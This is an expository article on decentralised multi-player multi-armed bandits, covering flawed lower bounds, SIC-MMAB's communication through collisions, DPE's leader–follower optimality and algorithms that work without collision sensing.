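In 2010, Liu and Zhao published the first non-trivial lower bound for decentralised players, which was higher than the centralised bound. Besson and Kaufmann later raised it to M times the centralised bound. Boursier and Perchet (2019) disproved both results in *SIC-MMAB* with an algorithm whose players share their observations through deliberate collisions. Its regret falls below both bounds when there are enough players and the gaps are small enough. The factor M is correct only for players who make no use of their collisions.

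### The two decentralised bounds

For Bernoulli arms, the bound of Liu and Zhao is

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σ_{a>M} Σ_{j≤M} (μ_M − μₐ) / kl(μₐ, μⱼ).

The terms with j = M add up to the centralised bound. The other terms have larger divergences, so they add less. The inner sum is what the players would lose if each explored arm a alone, one until it could rule out that arm a beats the best arm, another until it could rule out that arm a beats the second best, and so on.

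Besson and Kaufmann argued that every player has to make the hardest of these comparisons, the one with the M-th best arm. Their bound is therefore

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ M Σ_{a>M} (μ_M − μₐ) / kl(μₐ, μ_M).

On the five-arm instance with two players, the three constants are as follows.

| Mean of inferior arm | Centralised | Liu and Zhao | Besson and Kaufmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 7.10 |
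| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.93 | 2.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Total | 5.94 | 7.71 | 11.88 |

At a million rounds, these constants correspond to a regret of about 82, 107 and 164.

Besson and Kaufmann's decomposition of regret reduces the problem to counting the pulls of inferior arms. To obtain the factor M, they split Nₐ(T) into individual counts Nₐʲ(T), the number of times player j pulls arm a, and bounded each count separately.

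As in the centralised proof, they raised the mean of arm a to μ_M + ε. They then considered the event A that player j pulls arm a in more than T/(2M) rounds. On the true instance the arm is inferior, so A is unlikely. On the altered instance it is one of the best M arms. Besson and Kaufmann assumed that the players share those arms equally, which gives player j about T/M rounds on arm a and makes A very likely. With P and P′ for the probabilities on the two instances, their central inequality was

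E[Nₐʲ(T)] kl(μₐ, μ_M + ε) ≥ kl(P(A), P′(A)).

The right-hand side grows like log T. The left-hand side is player j's evidence from its own pulls of arm a. If the players have no other evidence about the arm, each needs at least log T / kl(μₐ, μ_M) pulls, and M players together need M times as many.

In the same paper, Besson and Kaufmann introduced MCTopM, an algorithm in which each player computes KL-UCB indices from its own observations and aims for one of the M arms with the highest indices. They proved that a player pulls each inferior arm at most about log T / kl(μₐ, μ_M) times, which exactly matched the lower bound on exploration. Such a match normally shows that neither bound can be improved, but here it showed only that MCTopM's players learn about inferior arms independently.

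The guarantees on total regret were far above the supposed lower bound. Boursier and Perchet give the bound for MCTopM, up to a constant factor, as M³ log T times the sum of 1/(μᵢ − μₖ)² over all pairs of arms. On the five-arm instance this is about 3,100 log T. They note that the guarantees for most algorithms of the time grew with the inverse square of the gaps, while the lower bounds grew only with the inverse. Collisions accounted for most of the regret, but the lower-bound proofs left them out. The guarantees were so far above the lower bounds that no algorithm came close enough to show that the lower bounds were wrong.

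### Ranks from Musical Chairs

SIC-MMAB works under collision sensing and requires all players to start in the same round. They know the number of arms K and the horizon T but not the number of players, and they can communicate only through the arms.

The players first need distinct ranks, so that they can take turns later. For about K log T rounds they follow Musical Chairs, a routine from a 2016 paper by Rosenski and colleagues. Each player pulls random arms until it has a round without a collision, and then stays on that arm. A player without a seat finds a free arm with probability at least 1/K in each round, so the chance that it is still searching at the end is at most

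(1 − 1/K)^(K log T) ≤ 1/T.

A failure adds at most M to the regret per round, so this risk increases the expected regret by only a bounded amount. With five arms and a million rounds, the routine takes 70 rounds.

During the next 2K rounds, the players count one another. The player on arm k waits there until round 2k and then moves up by one arm per round, returning to arm 1 after arm K. Two players who start on arms k and k′ collide exactly once, in round k + k′.

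Suppose three players have settled on arms 2, 5 and 7. The player on arm 5 collides in round 7, while it is waiting, and in round 12, after it has begun to move. The collision during the wait must involve a player from a lower arm, so this player's rank is 2. It collides twice in total, so there are three players. The other players work out their own ranks and the number of players in the same way.

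### Exploring in phases and sending the results

The players now alternate between exploration and communication. In exploration phase p, counting from zero, each player pulls every remaining arm 2^p times. The players move through the arms in the same order from different starting points, so they never collide.

After phase p, a player has pulled each remaining arm 2^(p+1) − 1 times. With Bernoulli rewards, the number of successes on an arm is an integer from 0 to 2^(p+1) − 1, so it fits in p + 1 bits. The player sends these bits to every other player in rounds reserved for that sender, receiver and arm.

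To receive a message, a player pulls the arm assigned to its rank. The sender pulls the receiver's arm to send a 1, which causes a collision, and its own assigned arm to send a 0. The other players stay on their own arms. For example, a player with 11 successes in 15 pulls sends 11 in binary, starting with the units digit, as 1, 1, 0, 1. The receiver observes two collisions, one round without a collision, and then another collision. When rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the sender randomly rounds their total up or down, with probabilities that keep the expected value correct.

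The messages are short because the number of digits grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. A record of 15 pulls takes 4 rounds to send, and a record of 8,191 pulls takes 13. If players reported each reward separately, they would need as many rounds for communication as for exploration.

Once the messages have arrived, all the players have the same totals, so they draw the same conclusions. For an arm pulled s times in total across players, they put a margin of √(2 log T / s) on either side of its average. If m players are still exploring, they reject an arm when at least m other arms are clearly better and accept an arm when it is clearly among the m best. One player moves to each accepted arm and stays there until the horizon, and the others begin the next phase with the remaining arms.

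This rough calculation uses the five-arm instance with two players and a million rounds, and assumes that every average equals the arm's true mean. The players reject the 0.4 arm after phase 8 and the 0.5 arm after phase 9. One player settles on the 0.9 arm after phase 10. The other keeps comparing the last two arms and settles on the 0.8 arm after phase 13, by which time the 0.7 arm has had about 18,400 pulls. Exploration adds about 3,200 to the regret in total. Communication takes 596 rounds and adds at most about 1,000, because two players can lose at most 1.7 per round.

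The exploration loss is 39 times the centralised bound of 82 and almost 20 times the larger decentralised bound of 164, so SIC-MMAB does not contradict the decentralised bound on this instance. Its constant is large because the algorithm uses wide confidence margins and can stop exploring an arm only at the end of a phase. It does contradict that bound when the number of players grows.

### Why the guarantee contradicts both bounds

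Boursier and Perchet proved that the regret of SIC-MMAB is at most

c₁ Σ_{a>M} min{ log T / (μ_M − μₐ), √(T log T) } + c₂ K M log T + c₃ K M³ (log min{ log T / Δ², T })²,

where Δ is the smallest gap, μ_M − μ_{M+1}, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that are the same for every instance and every number of players.

The first term is the regret from exploration. It has no factor of M because the players pool their observations, so together they need about as many pulls of each inferior arm as a single controller would with the same confidence margins. The second term is the regret from Musical Chairs, during which M players may occupy poor arms for about K log T rounds.

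The third term comes from communication. After phase p, one player in each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs sends the other messages of p + 1 digits about at most K arms, and each round of communication can add up to M to the regret. Over all phases, the digits add up to roughly half the square of the number of phases. The number of phases is of order log(log T / Δ²), because the number of pulls doubles each phase and exploration ends after about log T / Δ² pulls. For a fixed instance, the regret from communication therefore grows more slowly than log T.

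To see the conflict, suppose that the best M arms all have means extremely close to 1/2 and that the other K − M arms have mean 1/2 − δ. When δ is small, kl(1/2 − δ, 1/2) is about 2δ², and the bound of Besson and Kaufmann is about

M (K − M) log T / (2δ).

The first term of the SIC-MMAB guarantee is c₁ (K − M) log T / δ. The second term does not depend on δ, so it becomes negligible as δ shrinks, and the third becomes negligible as T grows. Since c₁ does not depend on the number of players, the guarantee falls below the supposed lower bound whenever M is larger than 2c₁ and δ is small enough. Liu and Zhao's bound has nearly the same value on this instance, because the best arms are almost equal and all comparisons are about equally hard. According to Boursier and Perchet, SIC-MMAB satisfies the conditions of both theorems, so both theorems must be false.

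The guarantee matches the centralised bound only in a limited sense. The second term, which contains a factor M, can exceed the exploration term when the gaps are large. With many players, the communication term can also dominate at practical horizons. At a million rounds, log T is 13.8, while M³ is already 27 for three players. Boursier and Perchet note this weakness, but in their simulations the regret of SIC-MMAB grew more slowly than that of MCTopM as the gaps became smaller.

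### The information in a collision

Boursier and Perchet trace Liu and Zhao's error to one assumption. The proof proceeds "by considering the best case that they [the players] do not collide". A collision always reduces reward in the round when it occurs. If that were its only effect, players who never collided would do at least as well as any others, and a lower bound on their regret would hold for everyone.

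But a collision can also reduce later losses. In the five-arm example, each player has pulled the 0.7 arm 2,047 times by the end of phase 10. Sending that record to the other player through collisions takes 11 rounds and loses at most 19 in reward. If the other player had to make the same number of pulls itself, it would lose about 205. The collision-free "best case" therefore does not minimize regret over the whole horizon.

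Besson and Kaufmann's mistake is harder to see, because their proof does include the collision indicator among a player's observations. The mistake is in their Lemma 12, which states the central inequality above. They used a chain rule to split the evidence from each round into two parts, one from the arm's draw and one from whether the player collided. The first part gives the usual product, the number of pulls times the divergence. They argued that the second part is zero.

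Besson and Kaufmann reasoned that someone who knew everything the other players had observed could work out which arms those players would pull next. That person would know in advance whether a collision would occur, and the answer would be the same on both instances because the players follow the same rules on both. A collision would therefore provide zero evidence. Besson and Kaufmann then averaged this zero over everything the other players might have observed, and got zero again.

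The averaging is invalid because the other players' observations have different distributions on the two instances, and a collision can reveal to player 1 part of what player 2 has observed. Suppose player 2 has pulled the 0.7 arm 490 times. The two have agreed that in a certain round player 2 will collide with player 1 if at least three quarters of those pulls gave a reward of 1, and will avoid a collision otherwise. The probability of a collision is below 1% if the arm's mean is 0.7 and above 99% if it is 0.8 or higher.

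When the true mean is 0.7, the outcome of this one round of communication gives player 1 an average of between 5 and 6 nats of evidence against a mean of 0.8. Player 1 would need about 200 pulls of the arm to collect as much alone, which would add 20 to the regret, while the round adds at most 1.7. The outcome is certain once player 2's record is known, so it adds no further evidence, which is why the term looked as if it should vanish.

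A corrected inequality needs an extra term for this evidence. If Iⱼ is the total that player j obtains from its collisions, then

E[Nₐʲ(T)] kl(μₐ, μ_M + ε) + Iⱼ ≥ kl(P(A), P′(A)).

A player can now satisfy the inequality with few pulls of its own if it learns enough from the others. Iⱼ is still limited, because collisions only pass on evidence that players have already collected. The players' combined pulls of arm a must therefore still supply log T nats, as the centralised bound requires.

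The bound therefore needs no factor of M when players can observe their collisions. The SIC-MMAB paper left open whether the algorithm's constant factor and the regret from its initialization were necessary. Proutiere and Wang soon removed both with a decentralised algorithm that has the same regret as an optimal centralised one.

### Players who ignore their collisions

Besson and Kaufmann published an erratum in 2019 that, according to Boursier and Perchet's survey, restricts the factor M to players who use no information from their collisions. If these players still see the draw of each arm they pull, even in a collision, the other players affect what a player observes only in ways that it ignores. Iⱼ is then zero, and the original inequality is correct. Each player faces a separate bandit problem and has to gather log T nats about every inferior arm from its own pulls.

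This restriction also helps explain the older result. In one version of Liu and Zhao's 2010 method, the players have ranks from the start and rotate over the best arms in a staggered order. The survey describes it as the first algorithm to use no collision information. Players of this kind do have to explore separately.

Equal sharing of the best arms also matters. A player who could stay on the 0.9 arm for good would have less reason to find out whether the 0.7 arm is slightly better than the 0.8 arm. Besson and Kaufmann required equal shares only on average, but their argument works only if the shares are equal in nearly every run. Suppose that each of two players settles permanently on one of the two best arms, with equal chances. Each player's average share of each arm is then T/2, as the condition requires. On the altered instance, however, a player spends many rounds on the raised arm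 in only half of all runs. P′(A) is then about 1/2, so kl(P(A), P′(A)) stays at about log 2 for large T instead of growing like log T.

The argument does not cover SIC-MMAB, both because its players settle permanently in this way and because of the missing collision term. The missing term matters more, because if the players rotated over the accepted arms instead, they would share those arms equally in every run but could still pool their statistics through collisions.

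Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, reach the factor-M constant under statistic sensing with a procedure called Alternate Exploration. They designed it for players who may act selfishly. Such a player could send false statistics to keep the best arm for itself, which is a good reason not to rely on messages.

Each player knows M and has a distinct rank. It keeps an ordered list of the M arms with the highest averages in its own record and pulls them in rotation, starting from a position that depends on its rank. When it reaches the last arm on the list, it tosses a coin to decide whether to pull that arm or explore one outside the list. It explores only arms whose upper confidence bound is higher than the last listed arm's average, and if there are none, it does not explore.

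As long as all the lists agree, only one player at a time is in the last position, so two players never explore in the same round and nobody collides. Exploration also replaces only pulls of the M-th best arm, which keeps its cost as low as possible. The players' lists disagree in only a bounded number of rounds on average, so the collisions in those rounds do not affect the constant. The regret of this procedure is

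M Σ_{a>M} (μ_M − μₐ) / kl(μₐ, μ_M) · log T + o(log T),

or about 11.88 log T on the five-arm instance with two players. This is exactly the bound that Besson and Kaufmann had claimed for all decentralised players. Here the factor of two over the centralised constant is the price of having both players learn everything for themselves.

The bounded number of disagreements can still be large. Boursier and Perchet point out in the survey that it is of order 1/Δ² when the smallest gap is Δ. The players have to agree on which arms are best and on their order, so two nearly equal good arms can cause many collisions, even though confusing them would add almost nothing to a single player's regret.

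The exact match also depends on the players having their ranks and knowing M at the start. Boursier and Perchet's complete algorithm must first establish both, and it does use collisions for this. The players pull arms at random and estimate M from how often they collide. With five arms, a player collides in 20% of rounds if there are two players and in 36% if there are three. A version of Musical Chairs then assigns the ranks, and a player knows it has found a free place when it gets a positive reward.

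This preparation adds a term of order (M K³ / μ_K) log T to the regret guarantee, where μ_K is the mean of the worst arm. The regret from exploration also grows as log T, but on the five-arm instance its constant is 11.88, while M K³ / μ_K is 625. The guarantee for the complete algorithm is therefore logarithmic but does not achieve the factor-M constant. Whether players could establish their ranks with less regret depends on what they can observe, since a reward of zero may or may not come from a collision.

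## Can players without a controller reach the bound exactly?

Players who observe their collisions can reach the centralised bound exactly. Proutiere and Wang proved this with an algorithm called DPE (Decentralized Parsimonious Exploration), whose regret divided by log T converges to the constant of Anantharam and colleagues. Wang, Proutiere and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits*, call it DPE1 to distinguish it from a second algorithm for players who send messages over a network.

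### Why one explorer is enough

The centralised bound fixes the total number of pulls that each inferior arm needs, but not which player makes them. On the five-arm instance with two players, the inferior arms need about 590 pulls over a million rounds, which one player can make alone. The other player can then stay on good arms, and nobody needs its observations. DPE calls the player that explores the leader and the other players followers.

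When only one player explores, the players also never pull two inferior arms in the same round, which would add extra regret. Komiyama and colleagues had already tried this with a central controller. Their modified algorithm chose all but one of the arms by average reward and the last by Thompson sampling. In simulations it lowered regret throughout, and by a large margin between about 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, but they proved no bound for it.

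If one of two players is always on the 0.9 arm, the remaining pull in each round is a single-player bandit problem on the other four arms, with means 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The Lai–Robbins constant for this problem is 5.94, exactly the same as the centralised constant for two players on all five arms.

The followers still need to know which arms are good. In SIC-MMAB, every player repeatedly sends its records to all the others, but in DPE the leader only has to announce the M arms that look best, and only when that set changes. Once the leader has good estimates, the set rarely changes.

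### Finding separate arms

Players in DPE, like those in SIC-MMAB, start without ranks and without knowing how many players there are. SIC-MMAB runs Musical Chairs for K log T rounds because its players cannot tell when everyone has settled on a separate arm. DPE's players check for this instead of waiting a fixed number of rounds.

The players work in blocks of K + 1 rounds. In the first round of a block, every player without a seat pulls a random arm and keeps it if there is no collision. During the other K rounds, seated players stay on their arms, while any player without a seat pulls each arm in order. A seated player therefore collides in these rounds if and only if somebody is still without a seat. The search ends after the first block without such a collision, and all the players know it has ended.

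With two players and five arms, each block succeeds with probability 4/5, so the search takes 7.5 rounds on average, regardless of the horizon T. A counting routine like that of SIC-MMAB then gives every player a rank and the value of M in about 2K more rounds. Players don't need to know T for either step. According to the survey by Boursier and Perchet, the whole initialization takes on the order of K²M rounds.

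### The leader's exploration and the followers' rotation

The player with the first rank becomes the leader. All players hold the same ordered list of the M arms with the highest averages in the leader's own record. In each block of M rounds, every player goes through the list once, starting from a different position, so no two players collide. This rotation lets the leader observe every listed arm without colliding, which would be impossible if each follower stayed on one arm.

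The leader departs from the rotation only at the listed arm with the lowest average, where it follows the coin-toss rule that every player later used in Alternate Exploration. It considers exploring the unlisted arms whose KL-UCB index, computed from its own pulls, is at least as high as that average. If there are any, the leader pulls a random one of them with probability 1/2 and the listed arm otherwise. The coin toss keeps the leader sampling the weakest listed arm, which it needs to do because it compares the indices of the unlisted arms with that arm's average.

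At the end of a block, the leader checks whether an unlisted arm has overtaken a listed one. If so, it sends a message to each of the M − 1 followers in turn. Players never collide in normal play, so a follower who collides knows that a message has begun. Each message takes M + K + 1 rounds. The first round opens it, the next M indicate the position of the arm that leaves the list, and the last K indicate the number of the arm that replaces it. In the M rounds, and again in the K rounds, the leader collides with the follower only in the round that matches the position or number.

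### A few blocks with two players

Suppose that 10,000 rounds have passed on the five-arm instance, the list contains the 0.9 and 0.8 arms, and the leader's averages all equal the true means. The leader has pulled the 0.7 arm 320 times, the 0.5 arm 42 times and the 0.4 arm 25 times. Its evidence that these arms are worse than the 0.8 arm is 9.01, 9.37 and 9.55 nats, respectively. Without the log log t term, the KL-UCB threshold is log 10,000 ≈ 9.21, so only the 0.7 arm is a candidate, because only its evidence is below the threshold.

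| Rounds | Leader's pulls | Follower's pulls | Coin toss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001–10,002 | 0.9, then 0.7 | 0.8, then 0.9 | Explore | 0.1 |
| 10,003–10,004 | 0.9, then 0.8 | 0.8, then 0.9 | Do not explore | 0 |
| 10,005–10,006 | 0.9, then 0.7 | 0.8, then 0.9 | Explore | 0.1 |

If the average stays at 0.7, the arm stops being a candidate after eight more pulls, when the evidence against it reaches 9.24 nats. It becomes a candidate again at about round 10,290, when log t reaches the same value. Each pull adds 0.028 nats, so from then on the leader explores this arm about once for every 3% increase in the number of rounds.

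Early in the game, the list may be wrong. Suppose it contains the 0.9 and 0.7 arms after a few hundred rounds. In the leader's record, the 0.7 arm has 37 successes in 50 pulls, an average of 0.74, and the 0.8 arm has 19 successes in 26 pulls, an average of 0.731. The leader then explores the 0.8 arm and receives a reward of 1. This raises the arm's average to 0.741, so it replaces the 0.7 arm on the list.

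The message takes eight rounds. If the 0.7 arm is in position 2 on the list and the 0.8 arm is arm number 2 of the five, the follower observes collisions only in the first, third and fifth rounds. The three collisions lose 1.7 each, and the other five rounds lose 0.1 each because the players are still on the old pair, for a total of 5.6. Staying with the old pair would lose 0.1 in every round, so the players recover the loss from the collisions in about 50 rounds.

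### The theorem and its proof

For Bernoulli arms with distinct means, under collision sensing, Proutiere and Wang proved that the regret of DPE satisfies

lim sup R(T) / log T ≤ Σ_{a>M} (μ_M − μₐ) / kl(μₐ, μ_M).

The "lim sup" is the largest value that the ratio keeps coming close to as T grows. DPE is uniformly good, so the lower bound of Anantharam and colleagues applies to it, with the same constant on the right-hand side. The ratio therefore converges to that constant, and DPE is asymptotically optimal.

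The main step of the proof shows that the list is wrong in only a finite expected number of rounds, even over an infinite horizon. Suppose the list contains an inferior arm and omits one of the best M arms. The leader pulls every listed arm in at least half of all blocks on average, so its reward averages for those arms soon become accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n rewards is off by more than δ with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite. With δ = 0.05, half the gap between the 0.8 and 0.7 arms, the sum is about 400. The lowest average on the list is therefore below the true mean of the omitted arm in all but a bounded expected number of rounds.

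The omitted arm is a candidate whenever its index is at least its true mean. Because of the log log t term in the threshold, the expected number of rounds in which the index falls below the true mean is also finite. In the remaining rounds, the leader explores the omitted arm with probability at least 1/(2K) per block. After a bounded expected number of pulls, the omitted arm's average is accurate enough to exceed the inferior arm's, and the leader adds the omitted arm to the list.

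This also limits communication. The list's membership can change only if the list was wrong before or is wrong after, so the expected number of changes is finite. Communicating each change takes (M − 1)(M + K + 1) rounds, which does not depend on T. The total regret from initialization, wrong lists and messages is therefore bounded by a constant that grows as the gap after the M-th arm shrinks.

In the remaining rounds, the list is correct and the leader's averages are accurate, and the followers incur no regret. The leader pulls each inferior arm a roughly log T / kl(μₐ, μ_M) times, as a single KL-UCB learner would. These pulls replace pulls of the M-th best arm, so their total regret is the constant in the theorem times log T.

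### The logarithmic terms in DPE and SIC-MMAB

| Source of regret | SIC-MMAB | DPE |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Order K M log T | Constant |
| Exploration | Centralised bound times a constant factor | Centralised bound |
| Communication | Order K M³ (log log T)² | Constant |

These are the growth rates on a fixed instance as T increases. SIC-MMAB fails to match the bound because of its initialization, not its communication. On the five-arm instance, two players who have settled on random separate arms earn an average of 1.32 per round instead of 1.7. Over 5 log T rounds, they lose about 1.9 log T. This adds about 1.9 to the centralised constant of 5.94, so SIC-MMAB would have a constant of about 7.8 even with perfect exploration.

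The larger difference is in exploration. With its confidence margins, SIC-MMAB needs about 800 log T pulls each of the 0.7 and 0.8 arms to tell them apart, even if the players could stop in the middle of a phase. DPE needs 35.5 log T pulls of the 0.7 arm. Some of this 22-fold difference comes from the divergence kl, which accounts for how little Bernoulli rewards vary when the mean is high. The rest arises because SIC-MMAB's players explore both arms equally often, which leaves both averages uncertain. The leader in DPE compares the 0.7 arm with an arm it has pulled in almost half of all rounds, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the 0.7 arm.

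### One player makes all the sacrifices

The theorem concerns the players' total regret, and in DPE the leader incurs all of the logarithmic part. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this unfair in *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*. They measure individual regret, the largest amount by which any player falls short of an equal share of the best possible reward. For DPE1, individual regret is of order K log T, the same order as the group's total regret. In their algorithm, SynCD, the players share the exploration, which reduces individual regret to order (K/M) log T. SynCD's individual regret was also substantially lower than DPE1's in their simulations.

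The unfairness in DPE is small at long horizons. On the five-arm instance, an equal share is 0.85 per round, or 850,000 over a million rounds, and the leader loses about 82 of that by exploring. SIC-MMAB is much less equal because each player settles on one arm for good. The player on the 0.8 arm falls 0.05 short in every round, which adds up to nearly 50,000. SynCD's distribution is more even, but Zhou and colleagues guarantee its total regret only up to a constant factor, and its communication grows with T, though only like log log T.

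Researchers have applied the leader–follower principle to other bandit problems. In a dueling bandit, a learner picks two arms in each round and observes only which one wins. *Multi-Player Approaches for Dueling Bandits* (2024) introduces an algorithm called Follow Your Leader, which can use any of several existing single-player methods. The paper also proposes a version without a leader, because relying on one explorer has limitations. The survey by Boursier and Perchet describes an algorithm inspired by DPE1 for selfish players who split the reward when they pick the same arm.

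### Conditions for an exact match

The theorem requires the M-th best arm to be strictly better than the next one. Suppose two players face means of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader samples both 0.8 arms in a constant fraction of rounds, and their averages keep overtaking each other. The difference between the averages behaves much like a random walk, which changes sign about √T times in T rounds, and each change triggers another message. By this rough argument, the messages alone would cause regret of order √T. A controller needs no messages, and Luedtke and colleagues proved that such a tie does not increase its constant. A tie between two of the best M arms does not cause this problem in DPE, because the set of best M arms stays the same.

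The players must also cooperate. The followers pull whatever arms the leader announces and keep no statistics to check the leader against. On the five-arm instance, a selfish leader could announce the 0.8 and 0.7 arms and keep the 0.9 arm for itself, raising its average reward from 0.85 to 0.9. With more than two players, a follower could interfere too. In their work on selfish players, Boursier and Perchet point out that a player cannot identify who collided with it, so a third player can alter a message without being caught. For the case in which players always observe both the arm's draw and any collision, they adapted SIC-MMAB so that everyone stops cooperating as soon as they detect a deviation, which removes the incentive to cheat. The adapted algorithm's total regret grows almost as slowly as a controller's.

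Collision signals have to be reliable, because DPE never repeats a message. Suppose the follower misses the last collision in the message about the 0.8 arm and therefore keeps the 0.7 arm on its list. The two players still don't collide in normal play, so neither notices the mistake. If the leader's list does not change again, the pair loses 0.1 every second round until the horizon. Any fixed positive probability of such an error makes expected regret linear in T.

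Finally, the players need a common clock, because the rotation and the meaning of each collision depend on the round number. With two players, a follower whose clock is one round behind would pull the same arm as the leader in every round of normal play. Neither would receive any reward, and the follower would mistake each collision for part of a message. In *SIC-MMAB*, Boursier and Perchet call a common starting time unrealistic for radio networks, where devices start and stop transmitting at different times.

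## What changes when players cannot detect collisions or are not synchronised?

A player without collision sensing sees only its reward. A positive reward proves that the player was alone on the arm, but a zero can come from either a collision or the arm itself. On the five-arm instance with two players, a follower in DPE that rotates over the 0.9 and 0.8 arms receives a zero in 15% of rounds even when nobody collides with it. If it treated each of these zeros as the start of a message, it would soon be pulling the wrong arms.

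Players can still send messages through collisions if they repeat each signal. Suppose the receiver stays on an arm with mean μ for n rounds. To send a 1, the sender pulls the same arm in all n rounds; to send a 0, it stays away. The receiver reads a 1 if all its rewards are zero. A 1 therefore always arrives correctly, but the receiver misreads a 0 with probability

(1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−μn).

A misread bit can leave players on the wrong arms until the horizon, causing regret proportional to T, so the published protocols are designed for an error probability of about 1/T. This takes n = (log T)/μ rounds per bit on an arm with mean μ. With a horizon of a million rounds, a bit takes 16 rounds on the 0.9 arm and about 1,380 on an arm with mean 0.01. The formula gives more rounds than necessary when the mean is high, and players who knew the 0.9 arm's mean would need only six.

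Communication in DPE adds only a constant to the regret when players can detect collisions, but when they cannot, even one reliable message adds a multiple of log T. If each of the three collisions in the earlier DPE message lasted 16 rounds, together they would add about 82 to the regret, as much as the centralised bound for all one million rounds.

### From random pulls to a shared good arm

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) proved the first regret guarantees for this kind of feedback. In its first algorithm, players send no messages. Each player knows M and pulls arms at random, so it can calculate how often it collides. With two players and five arms, a player is alone in 80% of its pulls, so dividing its average reward from an arm by 0.8 gives an unbiased estimate of the arm's mean.

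Once a player sees a clear gap between the M-th best arm and the next, it knows which M arms are best. It then keeps pulling at random for 24 times as long as it has taken so far, because the other players' corrections are valid only while everyone pulls at random. Finally, it plays Musical Chairs on those arms and settles on the first one that gives it a positive reward.

The regret is of order KM log T/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the M-th best arm and the next. A controller also needs about log T/Δ² observations to separate these two arms, but loses only Δ per observation. Random play on the five-arm instance loses 0.64 per round out of a possible 1.7. With the constants in the proof, the first phase on this instance would last over two million rounds, so players with a horizon of one million would never finish it. A second algorithm by Lugosi and Mehrabian replaces 1/Δ² with 1/Δ, but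 the players must know a lower bound on μ_M, and the regret gains a term of order K²M(log T)²/μ_M.

Boursier and Perchet adapted SIC-MMAB in two ways. If players repeat every bit of their statistics often enough, communication adds more regret than exploration does, and the regret grows like log T (log log T)². In SIC-MMAB2, players therefore announce only which arms they have accepted or rejected. The regret is then of order log T, but each player has to learn from its own observations, so the regret again includes the factor M.

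Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information*, removed that factor by using efficient error-correcting codes for the Z-channel, a channel in which one symbol always arrives intact and the other sometimes flips. By the standard capacity formula, the 0.9 arm can carry up to 0.76 bits per round in long messages, and the 0.4 arm up to 0.25. A code must still have a length of order log T to bring the error probability down to 1/T, but the players need these rounds once per message, not once per bit.

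The EC-SIC algorithm also keeps the messages short. Players round their averages to a precision that depends on Δ, which takes seven bits when Δ = 0.1. Longer exploration phases keep the number of messages from growing with T. The players must know Δ and a lower bound on the smallest mean.

Dependence on that smallest mean, μ_K, is a serious weakness of both SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC. Their players search all K arms, including the worst, for one to occupy, and allow log T/μ_K rounds for each test. An arm that almost never gives a reward can therefore delay all the players, even though none of them would want to use it.

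In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (Huang, Combes and Trinh, 2022), the players first agree on one good arm and use only that arm to communicate. In phase p of the search, each player pulls random arms and accepts those with an average reward of at least 2^(1−p). The players then vote on each arm in turn. Players who rejected the arm pull it in every round of the vote, while those who accepted it pull random arms. If an accepting player receives a positive reward from the arm, nobody can have rejected it. With high probability, all players reach this conclusion in the same vote, and the chosen arm's mean reward is at least one eighth of the highest mean.

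The search takes about K² log T/μ₁ rounds, where μ₁ is the highest mean. Each player can lose at most μ₁ in a round, so μ₁ cancels and the total loss is of order K²M log T. The same cancellation applies to every later bit, because when the good arm rarely gives a reward, a bit takes longer to send but the players lose less per round. To assign ranks, the players run Musical Chairs using time slots on the good arm instead of separate arms.

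On the five-arm instance, with a horizon of a million rounds and an error probability of 1/T, no arm passes the first phase because an arm must average 1 to pass. The threshold falls to 0.5 in the second phase, and the 0.9 arm passes because it averages 0.72 after collisions. If it is the first arm in the vote, the search ends after about 3,600 rounds. By then the players have lost roughly 3,100 in reward, which is 38 times the centralised bound.

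The table below gives the coefficients of log T in the regret guarantees, without constant factors. S is the sum of 1/(μ_M − μₐ) over the arms outside the best M, and E is the error exponent, the rate at which the best code's error probability falls as the code gets longer. The values are for two players on the five-arm instance.

| Algorithm | Exploration | Other terms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
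| Central controller | S | None | 15.8 |
| Random pulls, then Musical Chairs | KM/Δ² | None | 1,000 |
| SIC-MMAB2 | M S | K²M/μ_K | 32 + 125 |
| EC-SIC | S | KM/μ_K + KM² log(1/Δ)/E | 16 + 25 + 46/E |
| Good arm | S | K²M + KM² (log(1/Δ))² | 16 + 50 + 106 |

The values omit constant factors, so they show only how each guarantee depends on the instance. If the worst mean drops from 0.4 to 0.001, the second term for SIC-MMAB2 rises from 125 to 50,000, while the other terms of the good-arm algorithm stay the same. Huang and colleagues simulated such a case with five arms, two players and 100,000 rounds. SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC never began to explore because Musical Chairs alone took more than half the rounds.

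The exploration term in the good-arm algorithm's regret bound depends on the gaps in the same way as the centralised bound. The other terms have no counterpart in the centralised bound, and they remain significant over long horizons because they also grow like log T. They matter least when the gaps are small, because S grows like 1/Δ while they grow only like the square of log(1/Δ).

The method depends on collisions giving exactly zero reward. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan, 2021) allows collisions to give random rewards with an unknown mean no higher than that of the worst arm. A single positive reward no longer rules out a collision, so the receiver has to detect a drop in an arm's average reward. The regret is still logarithmic, with a leading term of order M(K − M)K² log T/Δ.

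### Is the centralised constant attainable?

It is not known whether players without collision sensing can exactly match the constant of Anantharam and colleagues. Huang and colleagues state that they do not know if the centralised bound is attainable. *Meet Me at the Arm* (Hu and Pacchiano, 2025; conference version 2026) proves logarithmic regret without sensing for arms that can each serve several players, up to an unknown capacity. It describes lower bounds for decentralised players without sensing as an open problem.

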